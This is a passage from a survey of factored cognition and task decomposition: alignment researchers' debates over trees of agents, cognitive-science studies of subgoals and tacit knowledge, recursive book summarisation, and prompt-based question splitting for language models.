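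Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of these trees, thought Wentworth had inferred too much from companies. Employees have different interests, which economic theories of the firm blame for much of the waste in organisations. Copies of a single agent would have no such conflicts, as Christiano and colleagues had also argued, and could spend almost unlimited labour on coordination. Wentworth replied that the startups where he had worked, with about 20 people who generally wanted the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought the main problem was a lack of information about what other people's work needed and was worth.

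Another commenter supported this with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules for going out. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Even though they trusted each other to report honestly, setting a price saved them a great deal of negotiation. This is only one household, but it shows that shared goals don't remove coordination overhead.

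Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised two further differences between companies and trees of AI models. Developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that, if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing such methods on people. Shah also pointed out that a tree could be far larger than any human organisation. If every agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that almost any failing idea could be defended by supposing that it works at an enormous scale.

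He also thought that a huge tree would create another problem, because someone in it would ignore their question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it on, and people at each higher level again select for persuasiveness. The messages that reach the top may then be the most convincing rather than the most accurate, even if everyone is honest. Nobody has shown this in an experiment, though Ought's judges did tend to believe what they read.

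Wentworth conceded that markets and production lines divide some work very well. But he objected that supervising AI by this method would require people to split nearly every subproblem, and that a single subproblem they couldn't split might ruin the result.

### Long thought as a series of small steps

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a series of posts by a newcomer who had just finished a master's degree. The last post begins with an idea that favours the defenders. People typically multiply 12 by 17 in their head by adding 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. Harth argued that all extended thinking works like this, and that the mind repeatedly replaces a question it can't answer with one it can. A hundred years of thought would then already be a long sequence of small steps, and it might not matter whether one person takes them all.

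Harth concluded that it does matter, because people choose each question based on the previous answers. Someone with an hour can get through only so many rounds of questions and answers, however good the answers are. In Harth's rough model, each answer increases the person's understanding by a fraction *c*, so *t* questions multiply it by (1 + *c*)ᵗ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person in a tree asks 60 questions in an hour and each answer increases their understanding by 10 percent. Their understanding grows about 300-fold in that hour. A lone thinker gains 0.01 percent from each question, a thousandth as much, but catches up after about 57,000 questions. At five seconds each, those questions take two working weeks, and the lone thinker can then continue for decades.

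The model makes the generous assumption that the lone thinker's progress never slows. It also leaves out an obvious remedy, asking the helpers what to ask next. Harth replied that the helpers could answer this well only if they knew everything the person had learned so far, and that choosing the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem. Harth's evidence for the second claim was personal experience of getting stuck and of abandoning early drafts whose questions turned out to be the wrong ones.

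Harth was more hopeful about debate, in which the debaters already understand the answer and can divide the task themselves. One example is a proof about seven-dimensional spaces, written as seven claims. Finding the proof takes knowledge of the field, but a judge who knows only school algebra can check the claim that *x*² + *x* + 1 = (*x* + ½)² + ¾.

Harth gave an 85 percent chance that Ought would never get people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook if they were new to the subject and had 30 minutes each. Ought had already ended its trials by then, so the forecast is weak evidence about whether anyone could do it. A defender replied that he didn't expect a small group to manage this either, and doubted that Ought had ever expected it. The reply is consistent, but it gives up the most natural test, because if only trees far larger than any group of volunteers can succeed, no trial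 with volunteers can count against the hypothesis.

### Tree size and message length

Neither side expects a few dozen strangers with ten minutes each to do original research, and both accept that enough agents following rules could carry out any computation. They disagree about whether a tree of subtasks can be large enough to solve a difficult problem and still be made of steps whose purpose people understand.

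There are two separate obstacles in a later version of the sceptical argument. The first is that some computations stay slow however many helpers there are, because each step needs the result of the one before. For example, nobody knows a general way to speed up repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors are unknown. This dependence alone is no problem for factored cognition, since agents can take turns, each passing the short remainder to the next.

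The more serious obstacle arises when unfinished thinking is too big to pass to another agent. Defenders would split it across many agents. Sceptics expect the useful connections to run between the parts, as they did between the laser and the algorithm, where no single agent would see them. A larger tree adds storage and labour, but it helps with this problem only if someone knows which parts to bring together.

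### Planning with the whole map in view

Psychological studies of how individuals choose subgoals are the nearest thing to direct evidence on how people find ways to divide a task. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose a model in which people divide a task to reduce the computation that planning requires. Someone going from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café on the way, because the route from there is easier to work out.

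The model treats a task as a network of places. A planner at place *s* who heads for subgoal *z* gets the value

R(s, z) = E[−|π| − t],

where |π| is the number of places on the planned route, *t* is the time spent finding it, and E is the average over what the search might produce. The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. The best set of subgoals for an environment is the one that does best on average over all the journeys someone might need to make there.

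Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. *Breadth-first search* checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. In an open grid, searching everything within 20 steps covers about 840 squares. Stopping at the midpoint replaces this with two searches of 10 steps, each covering about 220 squares, which cuts the work by nearly half. Correa and colleagues found that a midpoint made the search longer for a planner who wanders at random, because the planner might well have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. The shape of the task also matters, because if every place had a direct link to every other, a stop could only lengthen the route.

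The researchers compared the model with other theories on 11,117 networks, then ran an experiment with 806 people on 30 of them. The model matched people's choices better than the two rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide a task. People's choices were matched even better by a simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, such as a bridge between two halves of a town.

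This suggests that splitting a task among a tree of context-limited agents helps when the task has bridges, and that people can often recognise them. It doesn't show that people can find the bridges without a map, since the rule depends on knowing the routes. The model also has a single planner that hands no work to others. If each subgoal needed a written explanation, fewer would be worth having.

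In another study from 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues examined what people leave out when they plan. Participants navigated mazes with scattered obstacles, then reported how aware of each obstacle they had been. In the researchers' model, a person keeps only some obstacles in mind, choosing the set that gives the best plan after subtracting a penalty for each one. People tended to be more aware of the obstacles in this set than of the others.

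This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a short subquestion, because it shows that people can ignore much of a problem and still plan well. But participants could see the whole maze while deciding what to ignore. In a tree, the person writing a question must decide what the answerer needs before knowing what the answerer will run into, as when the person at the root in the frog example left out the frog.

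### Problems that give no warning of the answer

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. On algebra problems, the ratings generally rose as people approached the answer. On insight problems, they stayed fairly flat until the solution came, usually all at once. In one, people had to work out how a prisoner with a rope half as long as he needed escaped from a tower by dividing the rope in half and tying the parts together. The answer is that he split it lengthwise.

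A person working in a decomposition tree has to decide which subquestions deserve more time and when to give up on one. On problems like algebra, their sense of progress gives them some guidance, much as the clicks in Simon's safe show when a dial is set correctly. The rope puzzle may offer no such signal, so a participant with ten minutes can't tell the next person whether a line of thought is worth continuing, and a manager can't tell which branch deserves more time.

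The finding doesn't show that insight needs one long stretch of thought. People may make progress without feeling it, and the puzzles take minutes rather than months. A hundred people who start afresh could well solve the rope puzzle sooner than one person who has settled on cutting the rope across. But that would be ensembling, because each would work on the whole puzzle.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

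The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this *tacit knowledge*, and one of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. If an expert's skill is mostly tacit, the expert can't put it into a subquestion of any length.

Research on chess suggests how much such knowledge there may be. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of them. Their study had only three players, and later work found that masters keep a small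 advantage even on random boards.

Standard notation can record a chess position in about 100 characters, so the position fits into a short message. If a master knows 50,000 patterns and each takes 50 characters to describe, the patterns fill 2.5 million characters, or 6,250 messages of 400 characters. A defender of factored cognition could give eight patterns to each of 6,250 agents, who would compare them with the board. The tree would be large, but far smaller than the ones Shah had in mind.

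But somebody would first have to write down the patterns, and chess masters can't list them. Wei Dai had similarly objected to Christiano that a skill learned through practice may work only when the brain that learned it sees the kind of input it practised on. Christiano answered that a tree could relearn the skill from the original evidence, such as records of games. Computer programs have learned chess without any master's explanations, but they learned by adjusting millions of numbers in one network and left no notes that people could divide and check.

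Seeing only part of something can also make that part harder to judge. James Tanaka and Martha Farah (1993) taught people the names of drawn faces and then tested their memory for single features. People recognised Larry's nose, for example, better in Larry's face than on its own, so the rest of the face helped them answer a question that was only about the nose. Houses showed no such effect, so the result doesn't apply to every kind of material. The face result resembles what happened in Ought's film trials with the paragraph about the heroine's bad days, where readers needed the whole paragraph to see the affection because no single sentence showed it.

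In hiring, judging applicants item by item works better than judging them as a whole. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) combined studies in which experts and formulas used information such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how well applicants would do. Experts' predictions correlated 0.28 with job performance when they weighed the information as a whole, compared with 0.44 for formulas that added up the separate scores. The formulas did better even than experts who knew the jobs well.

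This favours using a fixed rule to combine the judgments in factored evaluation, but it is weaker evidence that a tree could judge a new kind of question. Employers already know which qualities to score and can check their formulas against how earlier recruits performed, and the interviewers who rate candidates have met the whole person.

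## Summarising whole books piece by piece, from 2021

A novel is easy to cut into passages, but its summary is hard to judge because reading the whole book takes a person more than a working day. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used this task to test supervision in small steps. Christiano, who had earlier tested amplification on symbolic tasks, helped manage the project. Their model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so the researchers had to work within a strict context limit.

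### From passages to a book

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or 450 words, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries and the model summarises the result. These two steps repeat until one summary covers the whole book. With each text, the model also gets as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit, to give it context from earlier in the story.

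The number of levels depends on how much each summary shortens its text. If a book has *L* words, the final summary can have at most *S* words, and each level divides the length by *c*, the number of levels is the smallest whole number *n* for which *L*/*c*ⁿ ≤ *S*. For a book of 100,000 words, a final summary of at most 300 words and a compression rate of 5, the text shrinks to 20,000 words, then 4,000, 800 and 160, which takes four levels. At a rate of 10, it would take three. Wu and colleagues aimed for rates between 5 and 10, and their trees usually had four levels. With their group sizes, the same book would produce about 220 summaries of passages, then 20, 3 and 1 at the levels above.

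The program made every split by a fixed rule, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find a good way to divide a task. The rule also made all the tasks alike, so one model could learn every level.

### Judging one node at a time

Human labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's own summaries and chose the better one. A *reward model* learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

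Labellers could judge a summary without reading the book because they only had to decide whether it suited the text on the screen. For a node at the bottom of the tree, that text took about two and a half minutes to read. Higher up, it consisted of the summaries from the level below. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour. Together, that was over 50 times as long as the work on one node. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time spent on 100,000 summaries and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

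The drawback is that nobody compares the higher-level summaries with the book. If a lower-level summary names the wrong murderer, a labeller one level up should prefer a summary that faithfully repeats the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers and models to consult the original text, but the model's context window was too small and doing so would have made the labellers' task harder.

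### How readers rated the results

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 percent got a 5. Human-written summaries scored much higher on average, though some also got a 5 or 6.

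Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation in the model with 175 billion parameters, and by less in a model with 6 billion. It also made better use of the labellers' time. In a test on single passages, a small model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 human summaries, even though labellers took under two minutes to make a comparison and six and a half to write a summary.

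Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the one summary that joins them worked about as well as training on whole trees. This is encouraging for supervision, since people can teach the quicker tasks near the bottom and the skill carries over to the top. Training on the upper levels was supposed to help the model turn a string of events into a coherent story, but it brought no gain. The last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

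On BookSum, a collection of well-known books with summaries from study-guide websites, the large model scored 43.2 for word overlap with the reference summaries after training on openings, and 41.5 after training on whole trees. The best earlier system scored 39.5 and the small model 36.8. The scores for the large and small models are for the summaries one level below the top, joined together, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references. GPT-3 may have seen some of the BookSum material in training.

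Memorisation was an even bigger problem with NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model that read only the summaries scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct answers, while the best system with access to the full text scored 32.0. GPT-3 with no text at all did about as well as that best system, so it evidently knew many of the stories already. When the researchers replaced many of the characters' names in a Harry Potter book, the summary still mentioned Voldemort.

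They also tried passing the question down the tree, so that each summary could keep what was relevant to it. In their own check of 100 questions, they could answer 29 correctly from these summaries, compared with 10 from the ordinary ones. A general summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which will matter. Knowing the question makes it possible to keep the relevant details at each node, but the whole tree has to be run again for every question.

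### What the tree lost

The summaries often read as lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters. In a summary of the novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, which received a 3, the narrator's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose, and then a basketball player called Nana does too. In the human-written summary, the narrator has one brother, Nana.

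Other errors arose because the model saw a passage without the rest of its chapter. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model, which had only the passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Once such an error is in a summary, it cannot be corrected at higher levels. Readers rated the full-book summaries lower than labellers rated the work at any single level, as one would expect if each level adds new mistakes to those it receives.

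Themes are harder to recover, because every step can be correct and the result still incomplete. Wu and colleagues described a resentment that builds across a book through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. If every node omits its own detail, which is reasonable, the top node receives no evidence of the resentment, much as short quotes could not convey a film critic's affection in Ought's trials. Mysteries pose a similar problem, since a clue in chapter two may look unimportant until the last chapter. Giving the model earlier summaries doesn't help, because the explanation comes later.

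### Merging summaries or updating one

By 2023, language models could follow this procedure from written instructions, without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions. *Hierarchical merging* uses the 2021 tree of summaries. In *incremental updating*, the model reads the book in order and revises a running summary after each piece, so it has some context from earlier chapters when it reads each new one.

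Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 recent books and asked annotators to mark anything confusing in the summaries. Annotators marked 840 problems in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The researchers think the instructions are probably the reason, since merging only requires combining summaries, while updating requires choosing what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the rest.

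They then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problem and scored each summary by its percentage of problem-free sentences. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, summaries by the language model Claude 2 scored 91.1 with merging and 78.6 with updating. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, the scores were 90.3 and 90.9. The average book had 190,000 tokens, so the larger pieces reduced the number of steps from about 93 to 3, giving the running summary far fewer chances to deteriorate.

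Annotators preferred the updated summaries for detail in 83 percent of comparisons, but favoured the merged ones overall by 54 to 44 percent. They did not consult the books, so their preferences don't measure whether the summaries were accurate.

### Whether the summaries were true

Checking whether a summary is true requires people who know the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one of 26 new novels for pleasure, which saved most of the reading time. Five models summarised the novels by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 atomic claims (short statements that can be checked separately). The readers judged each claim and commented on each summary as a whole.

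| Model | Largest piece, in tokens | Claims faithful to the book | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% |

The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could read most of them whole. Its lead doesn't show that reading without splitting is better, because the model and the piece size changed together. GPT-4 Turbo was no more faithful than GPT-4, though its pieces were almost 50 times as large. The two models with large pieces did make fewer mistakes about the order of events.

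At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the end of the book, whereas the 2021 model tended to focus on the beginning. Using a fixed rule to split the book into a tree of summaries at least guarantees that every passage gets summarised, even if summaries higher in the tree leave it out.

Kim and colleagues tried to replace the readers with a model that checked one claim at a time. They measured how well it spotted false claims by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book, 0.26 with quotes the readers had picked as evidence, and 0.25 with passages found by a search program. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book, which Kim and colleagues still considered too unreliable. Half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning from the story. One reader remarked that the proper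 citation for a claim about writing style would be the entire book.

A tree of summaries makes it easier to find where an error began, because someone can trace a false statement down through the summaries to a passage. *VeriTrail* (2025) applies this idea to the *FABLES* novels, tracing claims through each level of summaries and the passages beneath them.

### Against one model that reads everything

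A fair comparison uses the same model for both methods. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested Llama 3.1, a family of open models, on 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents. The model either read the whole text in a single pass, up to its limit of 128,000 tokens, or summarised 8,000-token pieces and merged the summaries. They also tried including sentences from the original text when merging, either alongside the summaries or in place of them.

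The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The fact scores, out of 100, measure how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's. Omissions and additions both lower the score. For the last column, the researchers checked the claims about one novel by hand.

| Method | Fact score, books | Fact score, court documents | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 41.5 | 60.0% |
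| Plain merging | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging, with source sentences alongside | 45.6 | 49.7 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 | 48.8% |

Plain merging beat the single pass by about seven points on both kinds of text. It seems to have won by covering the important events better, since the two methods were almost equal in the hand check and on an automatic measure of agreement with the source. Adding source sentences gave the upper levels some of the evidence that Wu and colleagues had wanted them to have. The improvement in the last column is fragile, because the percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, and the difference from plain merging would then be three claims.

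The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. One version that passed only source passages upward had the best score for agreement with the books, 78.4, and the worst fact score, 21.8. It stayed close to the original wording but filled its summaries with minor scenes. The single pass was also at a disadvantage, because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the model never saw the end of the longer ones.

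Models with context windows of a million tokens or more no longer need to split a novel, but they still have trouble choosing what to include in a summary. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human and model summaries of 150 novels and found that the models wrote shorter, more general accounts and again concentrated on the endings. Famous books remain a poor test because models can summarise them from memory, and *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that such summaries were sometimes better than those written with the full text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists checking faithfulness as an open problem because models now make subtle errors, such as reversing cause and effect.

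In Ou and Lapata's same-model comparison, merging summaries with source sentences alongside gave the best coverage of the facts that experts consider important. The highest faithfulness score from readers is 90.9 percent, for Claude 3 Opus, which read most of its books whole but was also the strongest model in that test. The 2026 studies compare models with people or with their own memory, so they don't show whether a current model would write a better summary by working in pieces. A labeller also still needs 12 hours to read the book, however large the model's context window is.

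## Splitting questions for language models, from trained parsers to prompts

OpenAI's program divided every book by the same rule. Questions have no such obvious places to divide them, so a system that answers them in pieces must first work out what the pieces are. Researchers have mostly studied this with *multi-hop* questions, which need facts from more than one place. For example, someone can answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" with two lookups, called *hops*, one to find the first president (Sam Nujoma) and another to find his successor (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

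The second subquestion is self-contained, but writing it requires the answer to the first. In a comparison, such as which of two writers was born earlier, the lookups are independent and can run at the same time.

### Systems trained to split

*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of 34,689 questions that Ought later used in its GPT-2 trials. A program made simple questions harder by adding conditions, and paid workers rewrote the results in natural English.

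One of their examples asks which city hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. The first subquestion, about the author, returns two names, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski. Their birthplaces are Cardiff and Lviv, and only Lviv was a host city, so the extra name doesn't affect the final answer.

Talmor and Berant trained a small network to choose where to split each question, then sent each part to a search engine and used a program to pick answers from the results. The top answer was correct for 27.5 percent of questions, compared with 20.8 percent when the same search system received only the whole question. People with a search engine and up to four minutes per question answered 63 percent correctly. Some of the gain from splitting may come from making two attempts, because the system also searched for the whole question and kept the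 answer with the higher confidence score.

HotpotQA, a larger dataset, supplies ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, two with the necessary facts and eight as distractors. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) used it to test a system called DecompRC. It needed only 400 labelled splits for training because it copied its subquestions from the wording of the original question. One question was which team the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament plays for. DecompRC first found who the player was, Buddy Hield, and then put his name into a second subquestion about which team he plays for.

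DecompRC split each question in several ways, answered each version, and used a scoring model to choose among the answers. Its F1 score, which here measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, was 70.6 out of 100. A model that answered the questions without splitting them scored 67.1. When DecompRC chose the type of split before it had any answers, its score fell to 63.6, lower than the model that didn't split questions. Retelny and colleagues' crowd teams had earlier had similar trouble with fixed plans.

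The researchers also ran a small test similar to Ought's. People answered the subquestions from 50 split questions without seeing the originals. The researchers attributed seven of the 15 failures to the split. One original question was which animal races for a national title at a certain kind of college football game. The first subquestion was only which game, and several games fitted. The person answering it couldn't know that they needed the one with the animal race.

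Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, gave splits a standard notation. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing, and "#1" stands for the result of step 1. To find how many states border Colorado, the steps are:

1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

Crowd workers wrote splits for 83,978 questions without seeing the text, picture or database that contained the answers. Experts judged 97.4 percent of a sample of 500 splits correct. Trained people can evidently split questions of this kind well, but the wording of these questions already spells out most of the split, which is not true of Yudkowsky's example of inventing an optimisation method.

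Wolfson and colleagues then tried the splits on HotpotQA questions without the ten paragraphs, so the system had to search all of Wikipedia. A direct model scored 43.3. When they searched with the steps of a human-written split, then gave the same model the paragraphs they found and the original question, the score rose to 52.4. Splits from a trained parser gave 49.3. A system that also answered step by step scored only 44.6 with the human-written splits, partly because it couldn't carry out every type of operation. The splits therefore helped most clearly by finding better paragraphs.

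In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a system that learned to split questions without labelled examples. They matched each HotpotQA question with two similar ones from a collection of about 10 million simple questions, then trained a model to turn hard questions into simple ones. Translation systems can learn in a similar way from two languages without paired sentences.

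With these splits, the score rose from 77.0 to 80.1. Adding the subquestions without their answers brought no gain. Adding only the sentences that contained the answers worked just as well as including the subquestions too, so the subquestions were in effect search queries. Stronger models gained more, from 1.2 points for the weakest one tested to 3.1 for the strongest.

One of their examples has the same weakness as the frog tree. To find out whether Annie Morton, a model born in 1970, is older than Terry Richardson, the system asked when Terry Richardson was born and got an answer about a footballer born in 1999. It therefore answered "Annie Morton". The question is more likely about the fashion photographer of that name, born in 1965.

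| Test | Measure | Direct answer | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions (Talmor and Berant) | Top answer correct | 20.8% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA, ten paragraphs (Min and colleagues) | F1 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia (Wolfson and colleagues) | F1 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| HotpotQA, ten paragraphs (Perez and colleagues) | F1 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

### When one passage is enough

A good score on these datasets doesn't prove that a system combined facts. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested HotpotQA with a model that read each paragraph separately and could not connect them. The model scored 67.1, close to the best systems of the time. DecompRC's direct baseline worked the same way, so DecompRC had beaten a model that couldn't combine paragraphs.

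One question is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to find out that the reserve protects bonobos, then look up their former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it includes the former name, so a reader can answer the question without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

People could take such shortcuts too. They scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers withheld one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs. In a sample of 100 questions with linked hops, only 27 needed both hops. Harder distractors cut the model's score from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back up to 60.1.

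*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset built to block these shortcuts. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability *p*, and can guess the last answer without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through *k* hops succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ, so it can beat guessing only if *r* < *p*ᵏ. With invented values of *p* = 0.8, *k* = 4 and *r* = 0.5, working through the hops succeeds at most 41 percent of the time, and guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time.

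The researchers started from single-hop questions and joined two when the answer to one appeared in the other. They removed that answer from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?" They discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer the second question, or if it could answer the first without its paragraph. When searching for distractors, they left out the intermediate answers so that the distractors fitted the blanked question.

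MuSiQue contains about 25,000 questions that take two to four hops to answer. People scored 78.0 and the best model 49.8, a gap about three times as large as on earlier datasets. A model restricted to one paragraph scored about 30 points lower than on those datasets. MuSiQue is therefore a better test of composition, but results on it show little about how well a system can find a split, because its questions were built from the subquestions that the system has to recover.

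### Splitting by prompt

By 2022, large language models could learn a task from a few worked examples in their prompt, so researchers no longer had to train a separate model to split questions. The usual baseline was *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the examples include reasoning and the model writes its own steps and then its answer in a single call.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used one model call to split a problem and another to solve each subproblem, starting with the easiest. Suppose the task is to join the last letters of "paper, cloud, stone". The first call produces the subproblems "paper", "paper, cloud" and "paper, cloud, stone". The prompt for each later call contains the next subproblem, along with the earlier ones and their answers. The last prompt therefore already includes "rd", and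 the model only needs to add the "e" of "stone".

On lists of four words, a version of GPT-3 was right 94.0 percent of the time with least-to-most prompting and 84.2 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. On lists of twelve, the figures were 74.0 and 31.8 percent. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples instead of two raised its score only to 38.4 percent, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the gap. On SCAN, a test in which the model turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7 percent and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2. Each task has a simple splitting rule, which Zhou and colleagues demonstrated in the prompt, so the model only had to apply the rule to longer inputs.

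Ofir Press and colleagues introduced *self-ask* in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The *compositionality gap* is how often a model gets a multi-hop question wrong when it gets all the subquestions right. If a model answers both subquestions correctly for 50 questions but gets only 30 of those questions right, the gap is 20/50, or 40 percent. Press and colleagues found a gap of roughly 40 percent in GPT-3 models, and it did not shrink as the models grew, even though larger models knew more facts.

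With self-ask, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question, all in one text. For Namibia, it would write a question about who the first president was, answer "Sam Nujoma", and then write one about who succeeded him. A program can also pause the model after each follow-up question and get the answer from a search engine, which receives only that question. Press and colleagues reported that self-ask beat chain-of-thought prompting by 11 percentage points on a small set of questions they had written themselves, and by much less on MuSiQue.

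*Decomposed Prompting* (2022) separates the parts more strictly. One prompt, the *decomposer*, contains examples of how to split the task and sends each part to a *handler*, a model call with its own examples. One handler might receive "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and return a name, which the decomposer puts into the next question. A handler can also split its part further. Each handler needs examples of only one kind of subtask, so its prompt has room for more of them than a chain-of-thought prompt. This made the method better at answering questions about long texts. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) adds that different tasks can share the same handlers.

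The methods differ most in what the model sees when it produces the last answer about Namibia:

| Method | Calls to the model | In view at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | One | The original question and all reasoning so far |
| Self-ask | One, unless a search interrupts it | The original question, the follow-up questions and their answers |
| Least-to-most | One to split, then one per subproblem | The original question and the earlier subquestions with their answers |
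| *Decomposed Prompting* | One per subquestion, plus calls to the decomposer | Only "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" and the handler's examples |

Only the last method puts the model in the position of a factored cognition participant. In a shared context, the model can notice that an early subquestion was badly chosen, and it keeps details that nobody thought to pass on. A handler lacks that context, so a vague subquestion can mislead it, as with the two Terry Richardsons. But the rest of the task can't distract it, and developers can test or replace it separately. Least-to-most prompting falls between the two, and Zhou and colleagues merged its stages into a single call for school maths problems.

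### Recipes

In its 2022 tutorial, known as the primer, Ought taught readers to write decompositions as computer programs, which it called *recipes*. In outline, one recipe for amplification works like this:

```
answer(question, depth):
    if depth is 0: return model(question)
    subquestions = model("What would help to answer " + question)
    subanswers = answer(each subquestion, depth - 1)
    return model(question + subquestions + subanswers)
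```

If the model writes four subquestions each time, a depth of 2 takes 21 calls for answers and 5 for subquestions. An experimenter can change the depth by editing one number, whereas Ought's human trials needed new trees and more volunteers. The code also enforces a context limit, because it specifies exactly what text each call receives. The model still has to choose good subquestions, which a recipe can't guarantee. The primer was teaching material and did not report how deeper trees compared with shallow ones.

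### Splitting after reasoning models

These scores come from models far weaker than those of 2026. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models* to think at length in one context before they answer. Such a model can split a question in its own reasoning, so an instruction to do so may add little.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares answering the same subquestions in shared and separate contexts. Models without access to documents answer a question directly, answer a verified list of subquestions in one call, or answer them in separate calls that pass each result to the next. One question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Splitting did not make up for missing knowledge, but it helped models say "I don't know". This doesn't contradict the self-ask results, because the compositionality gap covers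 only questions for which the model already has the facts.

Splitting remains common in systems that search for documents, where it had helped most in 2020. *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a search system loses detail when it compresses a complex question into a single vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning). The order of the steps matters too. According to *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026), a search can miss the right passage if the subquestion lacks the name that the previous step should supply. Its method therefore treats comparison questions separately. Of the three ways of splitting that *Dep-Search* (2026) tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, the one that ignored dependencies between steps scored lowest.

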